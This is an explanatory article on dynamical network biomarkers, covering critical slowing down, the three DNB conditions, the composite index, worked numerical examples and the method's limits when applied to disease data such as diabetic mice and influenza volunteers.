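# Dynamical network biomarkers: finding the group of variables that leads a critical transition

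## Critical transitions and slow recovery before them

A dynamical network biomarker (DNB) is a group of variables, such as the activity levels of a set of genes, whose behaviour changes shortly before the system they belong to tips into another state. The variables fluctuate more widely, and they become more correlated with one another and less correlated with the system's other variables. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2012) proposed the idea in *Detecting early-warning signals for sudden deterioration of complex diseases* as a way to detect disease before its onset. Researchers have since applied it to epidemics and financial markets. It is an open question whether it could also identify the sectors of an economy that lead a shift toward AI-controlled functions, meaning tasks and decisions that an AI system settles without a human deciding the case. The method rests on an older theory of how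 systems behave as they near a threshold.

### Stable states, thresholds and hysteresis

A state is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. Many shallow lakes have two stable states. In one, the water is clear, rooted plants are abundant and algae are scarce. In the other, dense algae make the water turbid and shade out the plants. Each state tends to preserve itself. The sediment of a clear lake releases little phosphorus, which limits the growth of algae, while in a turbid lake phosphorus cycles between sediment and water and keeps feeding them.

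Suppose runoff from farmland raises the phosphorus level in a lake a little each year. For a long time the lake hardly changes. Then the phosphorus passes some level, the plants collapse, and the water turns turbid. This is a critical transition, an abrupt change of a system from one stable state to another after a slowly changing condition passes a threshold. Mathematicians call the threshold a bifurcation point.

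Reversing a critical transition usually takes more than returning conditions to the threshold at which it occurred. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007), in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, analysed long-term data from Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands. Its underwater plants disappeared in the late 1960s at total phosphorus above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and returned only at less than 0.10. At 0.15 the lake could therefore be clear or turbid, depending on its earlier state, which is called hysteresis. Field data from one lake cannot establish what causes the gap, but simulations with PCLake, a model of nutrients, algae, plants and a simplified food web, produce the same asymmetry. *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* reports that the phosphorus input at which a lake clears up is often lower than the input at which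 it turned turbid. The critical inputs also fall with a lake's area and depth, so a threshold measured in one lake is a poor guide to the threshold in another. For most systems the threshold is not known in advance, so researchers are interested in warning signs that do not depend on knowing it.

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes the two thresholds with a curve of balance points that folds back on itself. A third, unstable balance point lies between the clear and turbid states, and the slightest push from it sends the lake toward one or the other. This point marks the border of the region from which the lake still returns to clear water. As phosphorus rises, the clear state and this border move toward each other. At the threshold they meet and vanish, and only the turbid state remains. When phosphorus falls again, the turbid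 state meets the border at a lower phosphorus level.

Living cells can have the same structure, but only under certain conditions. In *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology*, Proverbio, Katz and Giordano (2025) model a gene whose product stimulates its own production. In one version, the gene can have two stable levels of activity only if its unstimulated production is below about 0.19 in the model's units. Above that value, there is only one level for any feedback strength, and the gene's activity rises smoothly as the feedback gets stronger. A jump also doesn't prove that a system was near a threshold, since a large enough outside shock can cause one by itself.

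### Why recovery slows

The approach of the stable state and the border has a consequence that an observer can measure before anything has tipped. Scheffer and colleagues show it with a minimal equation. Let x be the state of the system, a its stable level, b the unstable level above it, and c a positive constant, and let x change at the rate

dx/dt = c(x − a)(x − b).

Now push the system off its stable level by a small amount e. Close to a, the factor (x − b) is almost exactly −(b − a), so the deviation follows

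de/dt = −c(b − a)e.

A small disturbance shrinks exponentially at the rate r = c(b − a), where b − a is the distance between the stable state and the border. Halving this distance doubles the recovery time, and when the two meet, r is zero and the system no longer recovers. In more realistic models the relation may not be linear, but Scheffer and colleagues note that recovery still slows continuously, and that the slowing typically begins far from the threshold. This is called critical slowing down.

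### One variable with noise

One could test for critical slowing down by disturbing a system slightly and timing its return. For most natural systems that is impractical, but they undergo small disturbances all the time anyway. The standard model of such a system has one variable and random shocks. Write z(t) for the deviation from the stable level at measurement t. Then

z(t+1) = λ z(t) + ε(t),

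where ε(t) is a new random shock with variance σ² and λ is the share of a deviation that survives from one measurement to the next. With a time Δt between measurements, λ equals e^(−rΔt), so λ climbs toward 1 as the recovery rate r falls toward zero. (Scheffer and colleagues write α for this share and keep the letter λ for the rate in continuous time, which reaches zero at the threshold.)

Start with a single disturbance and no further shocks. After k steps it has shrunk to λ^k of its original size. Setting λ^k to one half and solving for k gives its half-life:

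half-life = ln 0.5 / ln λ.

With shocks at every step, the system never settles and the useful question becomes how widely it wanders. Variance, the mean squared distance from the average, measures this. Its square root, the standard deviation, has the same units as the variable itself and gives a typical distance from the average. Each new shock is independent of the deviation already there, so the two variances add up. If V is the variance in the long run, then V = λ²V + σ², and therefore

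V = σ² / (1 − λ²).

A third quantity is the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the Pearson correlation between a series and its own values one step earlier. The Pearson correlation of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means, divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when the variables move in perfect step, −1 when they move in perfect opposition, and 0 when they have no linear relation. In this model, the lag-1 autocorrelation equals λ.

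With shocks of variance 1, the model gives the following values.

| λ (also the lag-1 autocorrelation) | Half-life of a disturbance, in steps | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.26 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50.3 | 7.09 |

The shocks are equally strong in all three rows, but the rows differ in how much of the older shocks remains. At λ = 0.5, a shock from ten steps ago contributes about a millionth of its original variance to the present state, while at λ = 0.99 it still contributes 82 per cent. Near the threshold, both the half-life and the variance grow roughly in inverse proportion to 1 − λ, so halving the distance to the threshold roughly doubles both.

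### Variance and autocorrelation as early-warning signals

An early-warning signal is a statistic that should change before a critical transition. Rising variance and rising autocorrelation are the two signals that follow most directly from the model. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) describes how to look for them. The analyst first filters out any slow trend, because a trend by itself inflates both statistics. The analyst then slides a window along the series and computes the standard deviation and autocorrelation at each position. In the paper's worked examples, the window is half as long as the series. Kendall's τ, a rank measure from −1 to 1, then summarises how consistently the values rise.

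In a simulated harvested population that Scheffer and colleagues use as an illustration, the standard deviation rises from 0.016 far from collapse to 0.091 close to it, and the correlation between successive states rises from 0.76 to 0.90. The one-variable model predicts the direction of both changes correctly but underestimates the rise in standard deviation. With shocks of constant strength, the formula above predicts that this change in autocorrelation would increase the standard deviation by about half, but in the simulation it increases nearly sixfold.

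Controlled experiments with lasers and neurons have confirmed the slowing. The same review cites an analysis of eight abrupt climate shifts in the Earth's past that found a significant increase in autocorrelation before each one, and reports that variance in the brain's electrical signal may increase minutes before an epileptic seizure. The climate cases are encouraging, but because they are all known transitions, they cannot show how often autocorrelation rises without a transition following. Some sudden transitions give no warning, and variance may fail to increase even before a genuine threshold, as *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) points out. Shocks also often tip a system well before it reaches its threshold. A rising signal therefore indicates that the risk is growing, but not when the transition will happen.

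### Eigenvalues: the same idea for several variables

A lake, a body or an economy has many variables that affect one another, so a single λ is not enough. Suppose a system has two variables, and each one's deviation at the next step is 0.6 times its own current deviation plus 0.3 times the other's. If both start one unit above average, both deviations are 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. This pattern keeps its shape and is multiplied by 0.9 at each step. If one variable starts one unit above average and the other one unit below, their deviations are 0.3 and −0.3 after one step. This pattern also keeps its shape, but it is multiplied by 0.3 at each step.

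The numbers 0.9 and 0.3 are the system's eigenvalues, the factors by which patterns that keep their shape grow or shrink at each step. Any starting disturbance in this example is a mixture of the two patterns. The opposed movement, with eigenvalue 0.3, fades within a few steps and leaves the joint movement, with eigenvalue 0.9. The pattern that fades most slowly is called the slow mode, and its eigenvalue is the dominant eigenvalue. In a large system, the dominant eigenvalue has the same role as λ in the one-variable model, and its magnitude reaches 1 at the threshold. The DNB method uses the fact that variables can differ greatly in how strongly they take part in the slow mode.

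### The patient who still looks healthy

Chen and colleagues started from the observation that in many complex diseases, a long, quiet progression may end in abrupt deterioration. If that deterioration is a critical transition, the theory of slow recovery should apply to it. They therefore divide the course of a disease into a normal state, a pre-disease state and a disease state. The pre-disease state is the last stage of the normal state before the critical transition, and it is still reversible. Its counterpart in Lake Veluwe would be clear water at a phosphorus level of 0.19.

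*Hallmarks of the pre-disease state* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the concept, in which the body is still in a stable state but recovers from disturbances more and more slowly. The paper connects the idea to *Wei-Bing*, a traditional Chinese medicine term for heightened susceptibility before illness, which practitioners have recognised by experience and without quantitative criteria. Luonan Chen, the first author of the 2012 paper, is also an author of this one.

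Doctors would want to find this stage because of hysteresis. A modest improvement in conditions is enough to restore a safe distance from the threshold before it is crossed, but may achieve nothing afterwards. The idea that disease is reversible at this stage so far rests mainly on theory. The 2026 paper supports it with an experiment on a lung cancer model, in which genetic and drug interventions in a cellular signalling pathway called Wnt stopped tumours from changing from one type, adenocarcinoma, into another, squamous carcinoma, but only when made before the critical transition. The result fits the theory well, but it concerns a tumour changing type rather than a healthy person falling ill.

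The pre-disease state is hard to detect with ordinary biomarkers, which rely on differences in average levels, such as the concentration of a protein in patients compared with healthy people. At this stage the levels are usually too close to normal, so the test classifies the person as healthy. The one-variable model shows how this can happen. When λ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the average deviation stays at zero while the variance becomes almost forty times larger, so only the fluctuations indicate that the transition is near.

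Measuring fluctuations, however, normally takes a long series of measurements, and the series must be longer nearer the threshold. At λ = 0.99 a disturbance takes 69 steps to halve, so a hundred measurements, one per step, cover less than two half-lives. Patients give blood or tissue only a few times. For heart attacks and strokes there may be no earlier sample at all, because the early changes cause no symptoms that would send the patient to a doctor.

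Modern laboratories can measure thousands of molecules in each sample. The 2012 paper therefore aimed to use these measurements to find a warning in very few samples from a patient whose average values look normal, without a model of the disease.

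## The dominant group and the three conditions

The theory of slow recovery applies to a system as a whole, but an analyst with measurements of thousands of molecules needs to know which ones to watch. Chen and colleagues therefore worked out how strongly the slow mode appears in each measured variable. They first converted the variables into modes, where the approach to a threshold has a simple effect, and then converted that effect back into the variables. *Dynamical network biomarkers for identifying critical transitions and their driving networks* (Liu, Aihara and Chen, 2013) gives the full algebra.

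### From measured variables to modes

Suppose each sample contains n measured variables, z₁ to zₙ, such as the activity levels of n genes. Their next values depend in some way on their present values and on slowly changing conditions P, which in a disease might be accumulating genetic changes:

z(t+1) = f(z(t); P).

Nobody knows the function f for a living cell, but the derivation requires only that f is smooth and that the system has a stable balance point z̄. At this point, the levels stay the same from one step to the next when there are no shocks.

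Close to the balance point, a smooth function is almost a straight line, so each variable's next deviation is approximately a weighted sum of all the present deviations. This approximation is called linearisation. The two-variable system described earlier, with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, already has this form.

The weights still tie the variables together, so the next step is to find combinations that do not affect one another. In the two-variable system, these are half the sum of the deviations and half their difference. A system of n variables has n such combinations, y₁ to yₙ, provided that its eigenvalues are real numbers and all different. With random shocks added, each combination follows the one-variable model:

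yᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ yᵢ(t) + εᵢ(t).

Let λ₁ be the dominant eigenvalue, so that y₁ is the current size of the slow mode. Every measured variable is a mixture of the modes:

zᵢ = z̄ᵢ + sᵢ₁y₁ + sᵢ₂y₂ + … + sᵢₙyₙ.

The loading sᵢ₁ is how much variable i changes when the slow mode grows by one unit. It can be positive, negative or zero.

### The modes near the threshold

The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations, which is the numerator of the Pearson correlation. Let kᵢⱼ be the covariance of the shocks to modes i and j. One step multiplies the covariance of the two modes by λᵢλⱼ, and the new shocks add kᵢⱼ. In the long run these two effects balance, which gives

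Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) = kᵢⱼ / (1 − λᵢλⱼ).

For a single mode, with i = j, this is the variance formula of the one-variable model.

As λ₁ approaches 1 while the other eigenvalues stay clearly below it, the variance of y₁ grows without limit, because 1 − λ₁² goes to zero. All the other variances and covariances stay finite, including the covariances between y₁ and the other modes. The correlation between y₁ and any other mode goes to zero, because a finite covariance is divided by an ever larger standard deviation. Close enough to the threshold, one mode dominates the fluctuations of a system that may have thousands of variables. Liu and colleagues call this the key idea of the method.

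### Back to the measured variables

For the measured variables, the formulas now separate into a part that grows and a part that does not:

Var(zᵢ) = sᵢ₁² Var(y₁) + finite terms,

Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) = sᵢ₁ sⱼ₁ Var(y₁) + finite terms.

If a variable has a non-zero loading, its standard deviation grows without limit. If two variables have non-zero loadings, their covariance and the product of their standard deviations eventually grow at the same rate, so their correlation approaches 1 or −1. If only one of the two has a non-zero loading, their covariance stays finite while one standard deviation keeps growing, so their correlation goes to zero.

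The variables with non-zero loadings are the dominant group. From these results come the three DNB conditions, which the group should meet as the system approaches the threshold:

- The standard deviation of each member rises sharply.
- The correlation between any two members, in absolute value, rises toward 1.
- The correlation between a member and an outsider, in absolute value, falls toward 0.

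The correlations are taken as absolute values because two members whose loadings have opposite signs move in opposite directions and so are negatively correlated. Liu and colleagues also show that the standard deviations of variables outside the group stay finite, and that the correlations between those variables do not approach 1. A warning should therefore appear as a contrast between the dominant group and the rest of the system.

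Requiring real eigenvalues excludes systems that start to oscillate at the threshold. For example, suppose prey and predator populations fluctuate in cycles of equal size, with the predators a quarter of a cycle behind, and receive equally strong, independent shocks. As the fluctuations take longer to fade, both variances grow without limit, but the correlation stays at zero. A search for rising correlations between values measured at the same time would therefore miss both populations, even though both take full part in the slow movement.

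The shocks must also be small. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying early-warning signals of critical transitions with strong noise*, point out that strong shocks can tip a system that is still far from its threshold, where the straight-line approximation no longer describes its behaviour. In their one-variable simulation, standard deviation and autocorrelation warn of the transition when the noise is small but fail when it is large. They instead estimate means and covariances in successive windows and treat these statistics as the variables, because they fluctuate less than the raw data.

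### The composite index

Chen and colleagues combine the three conditions into a single number:

I = SD_d × PCC_d / PCC_o.

SD_d is the average standard deviation of the group's members, PCC_d is the average absolute correlation between members, and PCC_o is the average absolute correlation between members and variables outside the group. All three changes raise the index, so it should rise more steeply than any of its parts. The 2015 paper by Liu and colleagues adds a small positive constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

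Proverbio and colleagues describe the method as a combination of formal theory and heuristics, and the index is one of the heuristics. The derivation gives the direction in which each quantity changes, but no theorem shows that this product is the best way to combine them. The standard deviation also depends on the units of measurement, so measuring every variable in units half as large would double the index. No single value of I can therefore serve as a danger threshold for all systems. The index is informative when it rises over time, or when it is much higher than before in otherwise comparable samples.

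Researchers also disagree about whether adding correlations improves on using variances alone. *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals* (2025) reports simulations in which including covariances made the warning worse.

### A worked example

A system with three modes is large enough to show all three conditions. Let the modes receive independent shocks of variance 1, and let the deviations of three measured variables be

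z₁ = y₁ + y₂,

z₂ = y₁ − y₂,

z₃ = y₂ + y₃.

The loadings on the slow mode are 1, 1 and 0, so z₁ and z₂ form the dominant group and z₃ is outside it. We hold λ₂ and λ₃ at 0.5 and raise λ₁ from 0.6 to 0.9 and then to 0.99.

At λ₁ = 0.9 the slow mode has variance 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26, and each of the other modes has variance 1.33. The variance of z₁ is the sum of the variances of the slow mode and y₂, which is 6.60, so its standard deviation is 2.57. The same values hold for z₂. Because y₂ enters z₁ and z₂ with opposite signs, their covariance is 5.26 − 1.33 = 3.93, and their correlation is 3.93 / 6.60 = 0.60. The outsider shares only y₂ with the group. Its covariance with z₁ is 1.33 and its standard deviation is 1.63, so its correlation with z₁ is 1.33 / (2.57 × 1.63) = 0.32. Its correlation with z₂ is −0.32. The index is 2.57 × 0.60 / 0.32, or about 4.8.

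| λ₁ | Standard deviation in the group | Correlation within the group | Correlation with the outsider | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.70 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 2.57 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
| 0.99 | 7.18 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 60 |

Between the first and last rows, the standard deviation rises about fourfold, the internal correlation rises twelvefold, and the outside correlation falls to less than a quarter of its initial value. Together, these changes multiply the index by more than two hundred.

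In the first row, the two members, z₁ and z₂, are almost uncorrelated with each other, and each is more strongly correlated with the outsider, z₃. An analyst who grouped the variables by their correlations far from the threshold would pair z₁ or z₂ with z₃ and miss the dominant group. The group can be recognized only near the threshold, which is one reason finding it in measured data is a separate problem.

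At λ₁ = 0.6, each member of the group keeps 0.55 of its own deviation from one step to the next and takes on 0.05 of the other's. At λ₁ = 0.99, these weights are 0.745 and 0.245. The two members now do more to sustain each other's deviations, so a joint movement lasts much longer, while a difference between them still halves at every step. The outsider keeps half of its own deviation at every step and receives nothing from the group. It correlates with z₁ and z₂ only because a shock to y₂ reaches all three variables at once.

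Once the internal correlation is near 1, it can barely increase, so changes in the index depend on the other two quantities. Raising λ₁ from 0.99 to 0.999 roughly triples the standard deviation and reduces the outside correlation to about a third of its previous value. The index rises from 60 to about 610.

### Outsiders with a small loading

In the example, the outsider's loading is exactly zero. The fall in outside correlation depends on this premise, and measured systems will rarely satisfy it exactly. Suppose the outsider takes a small part in the slow mode:

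z₃ = 0.2y₁ + y₂ + y₃.

The standard deviations, the correlation within {z₁, z₂} and everything else stay the same, except for the average absolute outside correlation of the two members, which behaves differently.

| λ₁ | Outside correlation, loading 0 | Outside correlation, loading 0.2 | Index, loading 0 | Index, loading 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
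| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 60 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 610 | 24 |

With a loading of 0.2, the outside correlation falls until λ₁ reaches about 0.92, then rises toward 1. The condition on outsiders thus holds at a moderate distance from the threshold but fails close to it, where a warning is most urgent. An analyst would be wrong to read the rising outside correlation as a sign of returning safety.

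Strictly speaking, the theorem still holds, because any variable with a non-zero loading belongs to the dominant group. By that definition z₃ is a member, there are no outsiders, and all correlations should approach 1, as they do. Liu and colleagues (2015) state that the three conditions hold even when every variable is a member. But the condition on outsiders then applies to no variables, and the method can no longer single out one part of the system. Analysts usually want to separate variables with strong loadings from those with weak ones, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the outside correlation for that division.

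The index is more robust than the outside correlation alone. It still rises at every step in the table because the standard deviation outweighs the unfavourable change in the denominator, but it rises far less than with zero loading. Near the threshold, the index grows in proportion to the group's variance if the loading is zero, but with any fixed non-zero loading it eventually grows only in proportion to the standard deviation. It then adds almost nothing to a measurement of how widely the group fluctuates.

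### When a network is modular enough

The closer the system comes to the threshold, the smaller an outsider's loading must be. The outside correlation becomes misleading when the slow mode accounts for a large share of the outsider's own fluctuations. With a loading of 0.2, the slow mode supplies half of the variance of z₃ when λ₁ is about 0.992, but with a loading of 0.02, it does so only at about 0.9999. A loading ten times smaller lets the system come a hundred times closer to the threshold before the outside correlation becomes equally misleading. At λ₁ = 0.99, an outsider with a loading of 0.02 has an outside correlation of 0.11, the same to two decimals as one with a loading of zero. Since shocks often tip a real system well before it reaches its threshold, loadings of this size may never matter in practice.

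The size of a loading follows from the way influence passes through the network. Consider an outsider that keeps a share a of its own deviation at each step and receives influence from two group members with weights c₁ and c₂. In the slow mode, every variable must shrink by the same factor λ₁, so the outsider's loading s has to satisfy λ₁s = as + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the members' loadings. Therefore

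s = (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂) / (λ₁ − a).

In the example, with λ₁ = 0.9 and a = 0.5, a weight of only 0.04 from each member produces the loading of 0.2. Influences that look negligible over a single step accumulate because the slow mode acts in the same direction for many steps.

By the formula, a loading can be small because little influence passes from the group to the outsider, or because the influences of different members cancel. It can also be small because the outsider recovers quickly by itself, which makes λ₁ − a large. If the outsider in the example kept 0.8 of its deviation instead of 0.5, the same weak influence would give it a loading of 0.8, almost as high as the members'. Variables that recover slowly therefore easily become part of the slow mode, even when their links to the group are weak.

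The formula does not include influence from outsiders on members, so outsiders can affect the members strongly without acquiring a loading. The method therefore needs modularity in only one direction, with the group having little influence on the rest of the network. In a larger network, the group's indirect influence also counts, since a member may affect one outsider that then affects another.

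For some networks the premise can never hold exactly. If all influences are positive or zero, and every variable can affect every other along some path, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that every loading is positive. A densely connected network in which all variables reinforce one another will tend to fluctuate as a whole near a threshold. The loadings will be clearly unequal only if the network consists of parts that are strongly linked internally but weakly linked to each other, and one part is much closer to losing stability than the others. If two parts approach their thresholds together, two eigenvalues come close to 1 and the system may have two groups. Liu and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that several groups can appear near a transition, and noted that finding one of them is enough to give a warning. However, identifying every part of the system that is about to change would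 require finding all the groups.

### The five-gene simulation

Chen and colleagues illustrated the theory with a simulated network of five genes that regulate one another. *Utilizing Causal Network Markers to Identify Tipping Points ahead of Critical Transition* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same network and prints its equations. A parameter, P, changes slowly towards a threshold at P = 0. The balance point is (1, 0, 1, 3, 2) for every value of P, so only the fluctuations change. This is convenient for a demonstration but not quite realistic, because random shocks push gene 2 below its balance level of zero, and real genes cannot have negative activity.

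The eigenvalues of the linearised network are

0.74^|P|, 0.55, 0.37, 0.20 and 0.14.

Only the first eigenvalue depends on P. It equals 0.74 at |P| = 1, about 0.86 at |P| = 0.5 and about 0.97 at |P| = 0.1. The gap between the slow mode and the other four is therefore wide throughout, as the derivation assumes.

Genes 1 and 2 form the dominant group. The slow mode, calculated from the printed equations, has loadings 1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, so the two genes move by equal amounts in opposite directions and their correlation approaches −1. Gene 1's deviations last longer and longer as P approaches zero because the decay term that returns it to its balance level, −30|P|z₁, shrinks to zero. Gene 1 represses gene 2, so gene 2 deviates in the opposite direction. Bian and colleagues simulated the network to test their own marker, which is based on the direction of influence between variables, and it also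 rose steeply as P approached zero.

The other three genes have loadings of exactly zero, even though they are connected to the group. Genes 1 and 2 both repress gene 5, which acts on gene 4, which acts on genes 1 and 3. At the balance point the two repressions are equally strong. Since the slow mode raises one gene by as much as it lowers the other, their effects on gene 5 cancel and do not reach genes 4 and 3. The zero loadings therefore depend on an exact match between two coefficients, which there is no particular reason to expect evolution to produce.

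A small change to the equations shows how much depends on this match. Suppose gene 2 repressed gene 5 half as strongly, with the constant term adjusted to keep the balance point in place. The threshold would remain at P = 0, where the loadings of genes 3, 4 and 5 would be about 10, 6 and 4 per cent of gene 1's in size. The premise would no longer hold exactly, but the same two genes would still dominate the slow mode by a wide margin, because the other three recover quickly. The five-gene network is a favourable case in this respect, and the mismatch would be more worrying if the genes outside the group recovered almost as slowly as those in it.

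A shock to a variable outside the dominant group can also start the slow movement. The size of the slow mode equals the deviation of gene 1 minus the deviation of gene 3, so a shock to gene 3 excites the slow mode as much as a shock to gene 1 does, while a shock to gene 2 doesn't excite it at all. If something briefly raises gene 3, gene 3 soon returns to normal, but the shock leaves a lasting fall in gene 1 and a lasting rise in gene 2. The loadings identify only the variables in which the slow movement is visible, so we can't tell from the three conditions alone whether the group also causes the transition.

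## Finding the group in measured data

An analyst looking for a dominant group usually has data on thousands of genes from a few dozen samples. The analyst can't check every possible group, because even a hundred genes can form about 10³⁰ groups. All versions of the method therefore narrow the search first.

### The search, step by step

The original form of the method needs several samples from each stage of a disease. A typical search runs as follows.

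1. Choose control samples, which show how widely each variable fluctuates and how strongly the variables correlate far from any threshold. They can come from healthy individuals or from the same individuals at an earlier time.
2. At each stage, calculate the standard deviation of every variable and keep the variables that fluctuate clearly more than in the controls.
3. Cluster the remaining variables by their correlations. Hierarchical clustering starts with each variable on its own and repeatedly merges the two most strongly correlated clusters, until any further merger would push the internal correlation below a cut-off.
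4. Calculate the composite index of each cluster, treating all other variables as outsiders. The cluster with the highest index is the candidate for that stage.
5. Compare the candidates across stages, and follow each of them through the other stages. If the index is much higher at one stage than elsewhere, that stage may be the pre-disease state.
6. Reshuffle the data and repeat the search many times to find out how high an index can get by chance.

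In *Detecting early-warning signals of type 1 diabetes and its leading biomolecular networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2013) ran a search of this kind on data from 35 mice of a strain that develops diabetes spontaneously. The data covered gene activity in the pancreatic lymph nodes at six ages, with four to seven mice per age. They clustered the genes without a separate filter, so the standard deviation affected the result only through the index. Two ages stood out, ten days with a cluster of 95 genes and eight weeks with a cluster of 96.

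High correlations are more likely to arise by chance in small samples, so the cut-off for merging clusters has to depend on the number of mice. For each age, Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 pairs of random series with one value per mouse, and set the cut-off at the correlation that only 5 per cent of the pairs exceeded. If the values are normally distributed and the correlations are taken in absolute value, the cut-off is 0.95 with four mice and 0.75 with seven.

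Small samples cause a second problem, which the cut-off does not solve. Unrelated genes have an average absolute correlation of 0.50 in four mice and 0.34 in seven. The outside correlation therefore can't fall toward zero as the theory predicts, and with four mice the ratio of internal to outside correlation can hardly exceed 2. A cluster of pure noise that just passes the cut-off has a ratio of 1.9. Liu and colleagues divide all correlations by their chance average before plotting them, but this factor cancels out in the index. With so few animals, differences in the index thus come mostly from the standard deviation, which has a standard error of about a third of its value when calculated from five samples.

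An alternative to clustering is to treat the search as an optimisation problem with several aims, as Vafaee (2016) does in *Using Multi-objective Optimization to Identify Dynamical Network Biomarkers as Early-warning Signals*. The computer then looks for solutions that cannot be improved on one aim without getting worse on another.

The last step, resampling, tests different things depending on what the analyst reshuffles. *Identifying Key Genes as Progression Indicators of Prostate Cancer with Castration Resistance* compares a group's score with scores from permuted gene activity values. If the analyst permutes each gene's values separately, all correlations disappear, and a high score in the real data shows only that the genes move together, which many genes also do in healthy tissue.

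To test whether a stage's high score could be due to chance, the analyst has to reshuffle which patients belong to it. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2017) did this for thyroid cancer in *Quantifying critical states of complex diseases using single-sample dynamic network biomarkers*, with a method that scores each patient separately. The average score was highest in stage III, which had 82 patients. They drew 82 patients at random from all stages 10,000 times, and 3.18 per cent of these random groups had a higher average than stage III. This percentage does not account for stage III being singled out because it had the highest average of the four stages. A stricter test would reshuffle patients among all four stages and pick the highest stage again each time.

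### Patients in place of repeated measurements

The theory describes how one system fluctuates over time, but a researcher can remove a mouse's lymph nodes only once. The standard deviation at eight weeks is therefore the spread among different mice of that age. Most DNB studies make this substitution. *Detection of critical transition states in complex diseases* (Hou, Liu and Zhang, 2026), for example, uses data from 50 rats killed at five different ages. Studies of human tumours often use the stage of the cancer in place of time as well, because many rely on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection that has different patients at each stage.

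The substitution works if the individuals behave like copies of one system, with the same balance point, the same loadings, the same distance from the threshold and independent shocks. The spread among many copies at one moment then equals the spread of a single copy over a long time. Using many individuals also has an advantage, because ten patients provide ten independent observations, while ten successive measurements of one patient near a threshold would be almost the same.

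If the patients are a mixture of subgroups, the substitution can produce a false signal. Suppose a share p of the patients at some stage has already fallen ill, and the illness raises the activity of certain genes by d. Among the ill patients, and likewise among the healthy ones, these genes fluctuate independently with variance 1. For all patients together,

variance of each gene = 1 + p(1 − p)d²,

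covariance of any two of these genes = p(1 − p)d².

These formulas have the same form as those for the slow mode, with the difference between ill and healthy patients replacing the slow movement. We can now add an outsider that the illness does not affect. It has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with each of the genes, both among the healthy and among the ill. With d = 4, the three conditions look like this.

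| Share already ill | Standard deviation | Correlation within the group | Correlation with the outsider | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 1.56 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

As the share of ill patients rises from zero to a half, all three conditions hold, although nobody's recovery from disturbances has slowed. When a tenth of the patients are ill, the average activity has risen by only 0.4, so a comparison of averages might easily miss the change. The index is then useful for detecting that some people in the population have already become ill, but it does not show that those who are still healthy are about to. Differences in sex, genes, treatment, laboratory or the mix of cell types in the tissue can create the same pattern.

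A distribution with two peaks, normally a sign of a mixture, may not distinguish a mixture of patient subgroups from an approaching transition, because Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Pre-Disease State of Single Sample*, describe two peaks as typical of DNB genes in the pre-disease state. Repeated samples from the same patients would be more informative, because each patient's values stay near one of two levels in a mixture but vary widely near a threshold. If the subgroups are known, the analyst can also calculate the standard deviations and correlations within each one.

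Patients may also differ in their distance from the threshold, which would dilute the signal. *Personalized Early-Warning Signals during Progression of Human Coronary Atherosclerosis* notes that people with the same visible disease can differ greatly, and that a method that requires many samples cannot make a prediction for one person.

### Adding one patient to a reference set

The single-sample method of 2017 scores each patient separately by comparing the patient with a fixed reference set, which must contain more than eight healthy samples. Liu and colleagues tested it on blood samples taken at 16 time points from 17 volunteers deliberately infected with influenza. They used 16 samples from the day before infection as the reference set.

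For each gene, the method first calculates how far the new sample lies from the reference average:

sED = |x − x̄|.

This replaces the standard deviation, and the analyst keeps only the genes with large values. For each pair of these genes, the analyst then calculates the correlation in the n reference samples, adds the new sample, and calculates it again:

sPCC = PCCₙ₊₁ − PCCₙ.

To judge whether the change is larger than chance would produce, Liu and colleagues divide it by its approximate standard error:

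Z = sPCC / [(1 − PCCₙ²) / (n − 1)].

They link two genes if the change is significant at the 1 per cent level, then cluster the resulting network and score each cluster with a modified composite index. In this index, the average sED replaces the standard deviation, and average absolute values of sPCC replace the correlations within the group and between the group and genes outside it. The cluster with the highest score is the candidate group for that patient.

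For the influenza data, Liu and colleagues used a score of 2.0, which they call an empirical value, as the warning level. All nine volunteers who became ill reached it before their symptoms appeared. One of the eight who stayed well also reached it. The groups of genes were large and differed from person to person. Three of the volunteers who became ill had groups of 350, 696 and 1,553 genes, and only 25 genes appeared in the groups of all nine.

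One sample contains only one value per gene, so it's worth asking where the information about correlation comes from. Let u and v be the new sample's deviations on two genes, measured in standard deviations of the reference set (with n in the denominator of the variance). The definition of the Pearson correlation then gives

PCCₙ₊₁ = [PCCₙ + uv/(n + 1)] / √{[1 + u²/(n + 1)][1 + v²/(n + 1)]}.

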